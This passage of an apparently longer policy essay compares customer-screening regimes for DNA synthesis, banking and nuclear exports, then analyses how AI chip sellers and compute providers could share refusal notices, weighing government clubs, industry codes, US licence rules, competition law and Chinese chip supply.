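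The consortium does little to test the first assumption. When a company joins, it has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC says the consortium does not require another test afterwards. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA and screens its orders, calls the system "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

*Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024) gives the best description of what companies do. Kane and Parker contacted 56 DNA providers and related organisations in late 2023, and 18 answered, including 14 consortium members and the consortium itself. Only seven regularly or randomly evaluated their own screening, for example by running test orders through it. Very few had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious customer to the police, although the founding protocol included a promise to make such reports.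 The authorities carried out both scheduled and unannounced audits of one company in Germany. The companies described their own practices, and those with weak screening had more reason to decline an interview, so practice across the industry is probably worse than these answers suggest.

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed that they could easily order gene fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. An outside test like this is better evidence than membership figures or interviews, because it doesn't depend on what the providers say about themselves.

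Screening costs less than the early German experience suggested. Free software now does much of the comparison, and most of the remaining cost is skilled staff time spent on orders the software flags. In Kane and Parker's interviews, three companies with their own screening systems did not find them too costly. The other established consortium members noticed the cost, but many thought it reasonable given the consequences of producing something dangerous. Seven organisations passed at least part of the screening cost on to customers. Hovde and colleagues, who advocate mandatory screening, found in their own interviews that the biggest cost was uncertainty about how much screening is enough, since a company can't tell whether it is spending more than its competitors or less than it should.

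Competition makes even a modest cost a problem. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that some customers prefer a supplier that delivers quickly and asks few questions. A company that skips the checks may win orders as well as save money. This helps explain why large American DNA companies have asked Congress to regulate them. They already pay for screening, and a law would make their competitors pay too. Companies can also use such requests to keep out new firms. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry influence over the regulator among the risks. Hovde and colleagues think it unlikely here, since the tools are cheap and dozens of small companies compete in specialised products.

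### From guidance to certified suppliers

American policy has gradually moved from trusting suppliers to testing them. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were to buy from companies that declared they screened. Only one Chinese company had made that declaration by January 2026, although researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American firms were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China.

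On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test whether the tools and the suppliers' checks can be defeated. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

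The policy puts the financial penalty on the buyer, who then has a reason to avoid careless suppliers. Laboratories without federal money have no such reason, so a company that serves only them can keep skipping the checks. Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap by covering the whole American market. Britain has only issued guidance so far, but ministers are considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. Hopkins expects that foreign companies may adopt screening without a treaty if the United States makes it a condition of selling there. This is plausible for companies that depend on American customers, but less so for those that sell mostly at home.

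### Banks

Banks have the longest experience with customer checks. After scandals over money that corrupt rulers placed with private banks, a group of large international banks met at Wolfsberg in Switzerland and published common principles for private banking in October 2000. Under the principles, banks should establish who really owns an account and where the money came from. The Wolfsberg Group later produced a questionnaire that banks use to vet one another before opening correspondent accounts, through which one bank makes payments for another. A bank with poor answers may lose access to dollar payments, so banks have some commercial reason to keep good checks. But the group does not inspect or fine its members.

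Wolfsberg membership does not guarantee that a bank's controls work, as the case of HSBC, a member, shows. In 2012 the bank agreed to pay American authorities about $1.9 billion after admitting serious failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. Mexican and Colombian traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. Government investigators exposed the failures, and the authorities imposed the penalty under the law.

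The governments' standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its recommendations, although they are not a treaty. Countries put the recommendations into national law, which binds the banks. Teams of experts from other countries periodically review each country's laws and how well they work, and FATF publishes the results. It also names countries with serious weaknesses on two public lists, usually called the grey list and the black list.

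*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund study by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Listed countries often have other troubles that put off investors, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, many governments have changed their laws to get off the list. By FATF's own count in 2022, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, but the same report found that countries did much worse at making the rules work.

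An independent experiment found the same weakness. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012), in *Global Shell Games*, posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. FATF's standards require such firms to identify their customers, but 48 percent of the replies contained no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy international pressure, followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

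Authorities recover very little illicit money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, put the share of laundered money that governments seize or freeze at well under 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, a strongly critical article, estimates that complying with the rules costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. Both estimates depend on guesses about hidden money, and neither counts crimes that the checks deterred or investigations that bank records helped. Even so, the estimates make it hard to argue that the checks pay for themselves through seizures.

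Customer checks also hurt lawful customers. A bank earns little from a small money-transfer company or a bank in a poor country, but one bad transaction could bring a huge fine, so it may close the account instead of investigating. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. This is consistent with banks avoiding risk, but low profits in those countries probably contributed.

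### Reactor vendors and Leybold

The companies that sell nuclear power reactors agreed on a code of conduct, which grew out of a meeting that the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, convened in October 2008. In *Principles of Conduct* (2013), the vendors promise "good faith efforts" on safety, security, environmental protection, compensation for nuclear damage, non-proliferation and ethics. A later version, *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), commits them to export strictly in line with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and with national law. Governments in the group had already accepted those guidelines, so on proliferation the code mostly repeats what the vendors' licences should require anyway.

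Nine companies signed the reactor vendors' code in 2011. World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* says that they included all current exporters of reactors. But the list of signatories in Eco-Business' *Nuclear plant manufacturers developed Principles of Conduct* contains no Chinese company, although China had already supplied reactors to Pakistan and other governments were disputing its sales at the time. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, counts seven countries whose companies sell reactors internationally, and the signatories came from all of them except China.

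The vendors check themselves. Carnegie Endowment's *Announcing the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters Principles of Conduct* (2011) describes a plan for the companies to evaluate their own experience and take over running the code. Public cases of a vendor refusing a sale because of the principles are hard to find, possibly because reactor sales are rare and governments supervise them closely, so a vendor seldom faces the choice alone.

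In the 1970s and 1980s, Leybold, a German maker of vacuum pumps and furnaces, supplied nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa that were outside international safeguards. *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002) cites an Iraqi trip report indicating that Leybold officials knew a foundry under discussion would make uranium metal for weapons. Iraq did not buy the foundry. Leybold denied knowingly supplying a weapons programme, but its officials conceded that many of its products had ended up in Iraq's secret centrifuge programme. Investigations in Germany and the United States led to no successful prosecution.

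Press reports and public criticism from American officials damaged Leybold's business in Japan and the United States. In October 1990 the company installed new management, which dismissed some staff. The company set up a central export control office in May 1991, and in March 1992 the board adopted a charter that put non-proliferation above commercial interests. For each inquiry, staff had to answer 26 questions about the customer and the intended use, such as whether an intermediary was involved or whether the buyer offered unusually generous terms. The shipping department could not release anything without the export control office's signature.

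By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases. After Leybold turned down an Indian order, it received the same request from a trading company in Bangkok and then from a firm in Moscow, and refused both. A company that keeps central records can recognise a repeated order, but only if the buyer comes back to the same company. Leybold also had trouble finding out who its customers were, because governments kept much of their information on front companies classified.

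Much of this account comes from Leybold's own officials, who had a reputation to repair. The letters Albright quotes are stronger evidence. In 1992 Leybold refused spare parts to Israel's Soreq nuclear research centre, although German law allowed the sale. The centre protested that it could not get compatible heating elements anywhere else and that some of its pumps might stop for good. Leybold also declined to put into service a furnace it had already sold to India, and paid a substantial penalty for breaking the contract. Albright says the new policy cost it tens of millions of marks in sales. Leybold could have done much less if it had only wanted to look careful.

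It is less clear how long the zeal lasted. Leybold's *Declaration of the Enduser* (2017) asks buyers to state their end use, so the company was still collecting such statements 25 years later, but the form doesn't show how often anyone checked the answers.

### When firms keep a standard

A company's incentive to cheat can be written as a comparison. If it gains s by skipping the checks, and would lose L if somebody found out, then skipping them pays when

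s > q × L

where q is the chance of discovery. Suppose a DNA company saves $2 million a year without checks and would lose $20 million of business after a scandal. Skipping them pays unless the yearly chance of discovery is above 2 / 20, or 10 percent. A consortium that never retests its members adds almost nothing to q, so even the threat of expulsion would do little.

Before its reform, Leybold had given little thought to limiting its exports. Damage to its reputation pushed it to change, because the press and American officials had criticised its exports openly and it had lost business as a result. At almost the same time, new German rules made its chief executive personally answerable for illegal exports. The management change of 1990 came before the stricter laws, which suggests that bad publicity started the reform, but liability gave the chief executive a personal reason to continue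 it. Because the two pressures overlapped, the case can't show whether either would have been enough alone. A careless sale by a cloud company or DNA provider may never become public, and then concern for its reputation gives the seller little reason to change.

Making access to a shared market conditional on following the rules has the widest reach, since it can influence companies and countries that no single court can punish. FATF's lists work this way, and the new American DNA policy is meant to. This approach has mostly been good for getting rules adopted. Whether anyone applies the rules depends on outside checks of actual conduct, such as the test purchases by Findley and colleagues or the unannounced audits in Germany, because a reviewer who reads only laws and manuals will miss a firm that ignores them.

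Purely voluntary standards have worked best where checks cost little relative to the product's price and a few firms hold most of the market. Large DNA producers meet these conditions, and many seem to take screening seriously. The standards have been least effective at reaching companies that never joined.

Heavier penalties also encourage firms to turn away lawful customers, as banks have done. Hovde and colleagues suggest reducing this problem in gene synthesis by having the government securely share its list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. Researchers at those institutions would then not have to prove their legitimacy with every order.

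## Could AI chip and cloud suppliers coordinate their customer checks?

Leybold refused an Indian order that later came back through Bangkok and Moscow. A competitor would not have recognised the order as one Leybold had refused. AI chip sellers and compute providers are in much the same position today, but they could agree on common checks and tell each other whom they have turned away, as governments in supplier regimes do with denial notices.

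### What a shared refusal adds

Suppose five suppliers offer the same product and each catches a barred buyer 80 percent of the time. If they check independently, a buyer who tries all five fails only if every one of them catches it. Its chance of success is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If the first supplier to refuse tells the other four, and they honour the refusal, the buyer has only one real attempt. Its chance of success falls to 20 percent, even though no supplier has become better at checking.

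In practice a refused buyer can come back under a new name. Let c be the chance that a supplier catches the buyer through its own checks, n the number of suppliers, and r the chance that a supplier recognises a refused buyer behind its new identity. Then

chance of success = 1 − c × [c + (1 − c) × r]ⁿ⁻¹

If suppliers recognise the buyer half the time, the result is 48 percent, so sharing loses more than half of its benefit. A notice that gives only a company's name is therefore of little use against shell companies. It also needs to list owners, delivery addresses and payment details, which are harder to replace.

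A supplier may also ignore the notices. If it still makes its own checks, a buyer refused elsewhere can try again there, so the buyer's overall chance of success is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. If the supplier makes no checks, the buyer always succeeds, as long as the supplier has enough to sell.

The benefit of sharing also shrinks when suppliers make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all rely on the same documents. Suppose a tenth of barred buyers have papers that fool every supplier, and each supplier catches the others 89 percent of the time, which keeps the average catch rate at 80 percent. Without sharing, about half of all barred buyers would succeed, compared with 67 percent when suppliers' errors are independent. With sharing, 20 percent would succeed in either case.

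| Situation, with five suppliers | Barred buyer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Independent checks | 67% |
| Independent checks, but a tenth of buyers can fool everyone | 50% |
| Shared refusals, new identity recognised half the time | 48% |
| Shared refusals, one supplier ignores notices but makes its own checks | 36% |
| Shared refusals, honoured by all | 20% |
| Shared refusals, one supplier makes no checks | 100% |

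Sharing refusals also spreads mistakes about lawful buyers. If five suppliers each wrongly and independently refuse 2 percent of lawful buyers, the chance that all five refuse the same lawful buyer is about three in a billion. If all five honour the first refusal, up to 2 percent of lawful buyers lose access to the whole market. The no-undercut rule reduces this danger because it requires governments only to consult, not to refuse. Suppliers could treat a refusal notice the same way, but some barred buyers would then persuade a supplier to sell to them.

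### Few chip makers, many compute providers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. On these figures, AI suppliers should find it much easier to coordinate than nuclear suppliers did.

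But barred buyers deal with only some of the suppliers in the chain. The Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines sells them to chip factories, and smugglers have no use for them. Smugglers deal with server makers and distributors, and companies that want to rent chips deal with compute providers. There are far more of these suppliers than there are chip designers.

| | Nuclear dual-use goods | AI chips | Rented computing power |
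|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6–59 makers per good | A few designers, many resellers | Many providers in many countries |
| Visibility | A state can hide a centrifuge plant | Large clusters need conspicuous amounts of electricity | The building is visible but the tenant is not |
| Resale | Few buyers for specialised parts | Many buyers for the same server | A tenant can resell access without moving anything |
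| Speed of change | Slow for centrifuges | New generations every year or two | Follows the chips |

Visibility helps most with the largest projects. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, too much to hide. The American limit on renting to companies from embargoed countries is far lower, at about 758 H100s. Those chips would fill 95 servers and draw about 1 megawatt before cooling, so the building housing them would look like any other small data centre.

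Sales records can also be misleading about where chips end up. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, while only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. According to Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Companies place the order there and have the chips delivered elsewhere. If a supplier shares only a refused buyer's billing address, other suppliers may therefore look in the wrong country.

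Because AI chips change quickly, suppliers have a reason to coordinate on customers as well as on products. Regimes usually take two to four years to change a control list, and a chip threshold may be out of date by then, but a dangerous buyer remains dangerous when the next chip comes out.

The money at stake is much larger than in most of the older cases. Leybold's new policy cost it tens of millions of marks in sales. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China was $7.9 billion, about 8 percent of its total, in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). This figure gives an idea of what a very cautious seller could lose, though it does not measure illegal sales.

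The number of suppliers affects coordination in two opposite ways. With two chip designers, sharing refusals would cut a barred buyer's chance only from 36 to 20 percent. With 50 compute providers checking independently, the buyer would be almost certain to succeed, so sharing could achieve far more. But it is also much harder to get 50 companies to cooperate. If each has a 98 percent chance of honouring the notices, the chance that all of them do is

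0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

For three chip designers it would be 94 percent. Chip designers are therefore easier to organise, but organising compute providers would help more. Because compute providers need chips, a few designers, or the government that regulates them, can make future supplies depend on how a provider checks its tenants.

### A club of governments

The most familiar design would apply the supplier regimes' methods to AI chips. Member governments would agree on common customer checks, backed by denial notices and a no-undercut rule.

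In late 2022, CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* proposed a coalition broader than Wassenaar that would include Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, and whose members would notify each other of exports in advance. Advance notice would remedy a weakness of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members report refusals but not approvals. Belfield goes further with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that met international safeguards for AI could import the most advanced chips. It would start with a unique ID number for each chip and a central registry, followed by records of each change of owner and random audits.

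Governments can compel companies to make checks, and they have better intelligence about front companies than any seller. If all the important governments impose the same duty, careful companies also don't lose orders to less careful competitors. According to CSIS, there was no such agreement in the 1990s when China began a project to make its own chips, and Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it equipment before American officials had finished discussing whether to license US companies.

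Whether allied governments could carry out such an agreement depends partly on their laws. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, written in early 2025, compares the powers of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with American ones. It finds that allies can generally put AI chips and chipmaking equipment on their control lists, even when no regime has done so. The EU has since done this for some chips. Other American powers have few equivalents:

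| American power | What it does | Allied equivalents in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Requires a licence for sales to named companies | None in the EU, which has to use sanctions; narrower powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Foreign Direct Product Rule | Covers goods made abroad with American technology | None of significance |
| Controls on services | Restrict help from companies and citizens even when no controlled item moves | Only for weapons of mass destruction |

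An allied government that receives a denial notice could therefore refuse a licence for a listed chip, but its export laws would usually not let it stop a company from renting computing power to the same customer. A club for chip sales could start with existing laws, but one for compute providers would need new ones.

Companies can also move production abroad when a government lacks extraterritorial powers. In 2019 Japan required individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms legally moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea.

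CSIS doesn't think weak laws are the whole explanation, since Japan and the Netherlands used old legal powers to control chipmaking equipment in 2023. Both announced their plans in March, but the Japanese controls didn't take effect until July and the Dutch ones until September. China imported $5 billion of this equipment in June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A club that announces controls before its members are ready to enforce them gives buyers time to stockpile.

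The closest thing to a club in 2026 is Pax Silica, which the US State Department announced in December 2025. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) describes its aims as joint investment, more secure supply chains and the protection of sensitive technology. Those aims do not include denial notices or common customer checks. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds it more transactional than the Biden administration's policies and less focused on restricting access to advanced AI.

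Membership has not yet brought members much trust either. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the partners at the launch, according to International Business Times UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* (2026). Taiwan and the EU, whose companies are essential to making the chips, attended only as guests. Eleven months later, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and the Emirates. Governments could still use Pax Silica to negotiate common checks, since it already includes many of those needed.

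### An industry code with outside audit

Companies could also agree on a code themselves and pay independent auditors to test it. This idea has fewer clear advocates in AI than the others. Egan and Heim proposed that the American government require compute providers to check their customers, although they also thought providers would need to cooperate. Belfield mentions outside auditors for large data centres, but also as part of government regulation. The closest thing to a private standard is Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use its software, but Nvidia set it alone.

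The case for a code is strongest where governments are slow or divided. Companies could revise their checks every few months, and no state could veto the changes. The code could also cover providers in countries that have no law on renting computing power. Some of those providers might accept a private auditor more readily than an American official. DNA companies' experience suggests that the audits would have to continue after a provider joins and include unannounced tests, such as a fake order from a shell company.

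A clearing house could handle notices of refused customers. A supplier that refused a customer would send the customer's details to the clearing house, and other suppliers could ask whether a new applicant matched anyone on file. The clearing house would answer only yes or no, without naming the supplier that had refused. Each company would then decide for itself whether to accept the applicant.

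The code's weakness is that a provider that wants to serve customers the code bars has no reason to join. Chip designers could solve this by selling only to certified providers, but that would give Nvidia a great deal of power over its customers, some of which compete with one another. The designers would also lose sales, so they may not do this without pressure from a government or a scandal.

### One state's licence conditions

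The United States has already adopted the remaining design in its November 2026 rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council were the main advocates. The rule binds foreign data centres. The Commerce Department will also consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system for countries that "tolerate evasion", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

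This design needs no agreement among suppliers or states, and it has force because most advanced AI chips depend on American technology. It also solves part of the shared-refusal problem. A buyer in Malaysia now usually needs a licence, so BIS receives an application whichever seller the buyer approaches and can recognise a second attempt even if the sellers don't share information. In most other countries, a sale that looks lawful needs no licence, so a seller who refuses a suspicious order has no application to file and BIS may not hear about it.

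According to WilmerHale, BIS can inform companies individually that they need a licence to send specified items to a particular person or destination. If one seller refused a suspicious buyer and reported it, BIS could write to the other sellers, who would then be legally required to get a licence before sending that buyer the specified items. This would work only if sellers reported such buyers and BIS investigated quickly enough for its letters to arrive before the next order.

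The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule used rewards as well as threats. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a company from a middle-tier country, such as India or Poland, could apply for certification as a trusted data centre operator. If it met the American conditions, it could obtain more than six times the computing power that the rule otherwise allowed for its whole country. The November rule abolished the existing certification scheme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight. A careful Malaysian operator can still apply for licences, but it can no longer earn a general status. The United States got its clearest results with China in the 1990s when it combined an offer with a threat, so abolishing certification may have been a mistake.

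Early reactions from the affected governments are fairly cooperative. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres should comply with US AI chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that he had also said they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) quotes a Singaporean statement that the country does not condone companies using it to get round other countries' laws. Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls itself, but it offers to help American officials make checks, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025. That visit evidently did not resolve American concerns, since the United States blacklisted the company seventeen months later.

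Partners also have to share information with each other. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help its investigations, despite repeated requests. This is only Singapore's account, but a partner has less reason to help if it gets little help in return.

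### Competition law and confidentiality

American competition law treats sharing a warning differently from agreeing to act on it. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information that helped them avoid fraudulent orders, because they had not agreed on how to use it. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), it ruled against clothing manufacturers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copied designs. The court rejected their argument that protecting themselves from piracy justified the agreement.

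A clearing house that answers yes or no would be more like the cement makers' exchange, as long as each supplier makes its own decisions. If suppliers promised to refuse every customer that another had refused, the arrangement would be more like the clothing makers' boycott. The legal risk is greatest for companies with a large share of the market, such as the leading chip designer. A court might be more lenient if the refused customer would have broken the law, but few companies will want to test this. European law also bans agreements that restrict competition, with exceptions that companies have to justify.

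The 20 percent figure in the opening calculation depends on suppliers honouring each other's refusals, so competition law threatens the most valuable part of the scheme. Government involvement is the simplest remedy. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from liability when they follow official rules for sharing suspicions about money laundering. Congress could pass a similar protection for chip sellers and compute providers. A licence requirement avoids the problem altogether, because a company can obey the law without making an agreement with its rivals.

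Confidentiality is easier to protect for refusals than for sales, because a refusal contains no price or delivery date and a supplier doesn't need to know which competitor issued it. Scrambling customers' names before sharing them would give only limited extra protection, since company names are public and an outsider could scramble them all and look for matches. Exact matching of scrambled names would also miss a company that had changed one word of its name. A trusted body that held the real details would catch more disguised buyers, but it would need strong security, limits on how long it kept a notice and a way for refused customers to appeal.

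### Lost sales and distrust of American control

Coordination protects a careful supplier from losing sales to other members, but not from losing sales that are prohibited for all of them. When the United States restricted chip technology in October 2022, the equipment maker Applied Materials cut its quarterly sales forecast by about $400 million, according to CSIS. Equipment makers also warned that lower revenue would leave them less to spend on research. If a group includes all the main producers, its members at least share this loss.

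The November rule spreads the loss less evenly. American companies can receive chips in the five listed countries without a licence, while local operators have to apply for one. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* predicts that regional providers with Chinese tenants will be hit hardest, and quotes an adviser to AI companies who expects new projects to be delayed by months. Some of the lost business will probably go to the regional data centres of American cloud companies, which face the same limit on Chinese tenants but can get chips for their other customers faster. A foreign government could reasonably suspect that the rule serves American commerce as well as security.

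American policy has also been inconsistent. The United States approved H200 sales to Chinese companies in the months before it told Malaysian data centres to limit what they rent to some of the same companies. A foreign supplier that gives up Chinese customers at Washington's request can't be sure that Washington won't later allow American companies to sell to them.

Okun and Viterale describe a further risk in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei chips could violate its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If China took the same view of shared refusals, a provider with business in both countries might break Chinese law by following a notice and American law by ignoring it. An analyst they quote overstates the American rule by summing it up as "you can't have Chinese customers,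 period". The rule allows rentals below the limit and lets companies apply for a licence above it, but a small provider may well refuse all Chinese customers anyway.

A club in which other governments helped write the criteria would reduce this distrust, though members would argue about whether China as a whole is the target. Okun and Viterale say that Southeast Asian governments have spent more than a decade asking the United States and China not to make them choose sides. The State Department is moving in the other direction. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a draft letter warning 35 countries that they cannot join China's AI framework as well. Such a demand may make the coalition more loyal, but will also shrink it, and the transit countries it most needs want to stay neutral.

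### Can Huawei and other Chinese makers fill the gap?

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main candidates for backfill. According to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025), BIS found that three Ascend models met the technical parameters for controlled AI chips. BIS warned that trading in them anywhere in the world risked breaking American law, because they were probably made with American technology.

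Huawei's output seems to have been the tighter limit. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. This estimate comes from the agency that runs the controls, and production has probably grown since.

The best recent evidence of a chip shortage in China comes from Chinese buyers. They sought American approval to buy 3.4 million H200s and similar chips, 17 times Kessler's figure for Huawei's annual output. They may have asked for more than they needed because they expected officials to cut their requests, but they would hardly have applied on this scale if Chinese makers could supply enough chips of the same quality. Some companies also rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or pay smugglers for them, which again suggests a shortage at home. This evidence does not show how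 much of the shortage is due to quality and how much to quantity.

Chinese developers' past choices are consistent with this. According to CSIS, DeepSeek trained R1, the model that surprised investors in early 2025, on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because capabilities no longer depend on hardware in the way the policy assumes. However, the size of the applications suggests that Chinese companies still want many more chips, even though better methods let developers achieve more with fewer.

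China's large home market helps backfill in the long run by giving Huawei enough customers to keep investing. For now, though, it probably also absorbs most of what Huawei makes and leaves little to sell to data centres in Southeast Asia. Stricter checks there would add to demand for Chinese chips, but Chinese factories can't expand quickly without advanced manufacturing equipment, much of which comes from the Netherlands and Japan. How soon Chinese makers have chips to spare for export therefore depends partly on whether the Dutch and Japanese governments keep their controls on that equipment.
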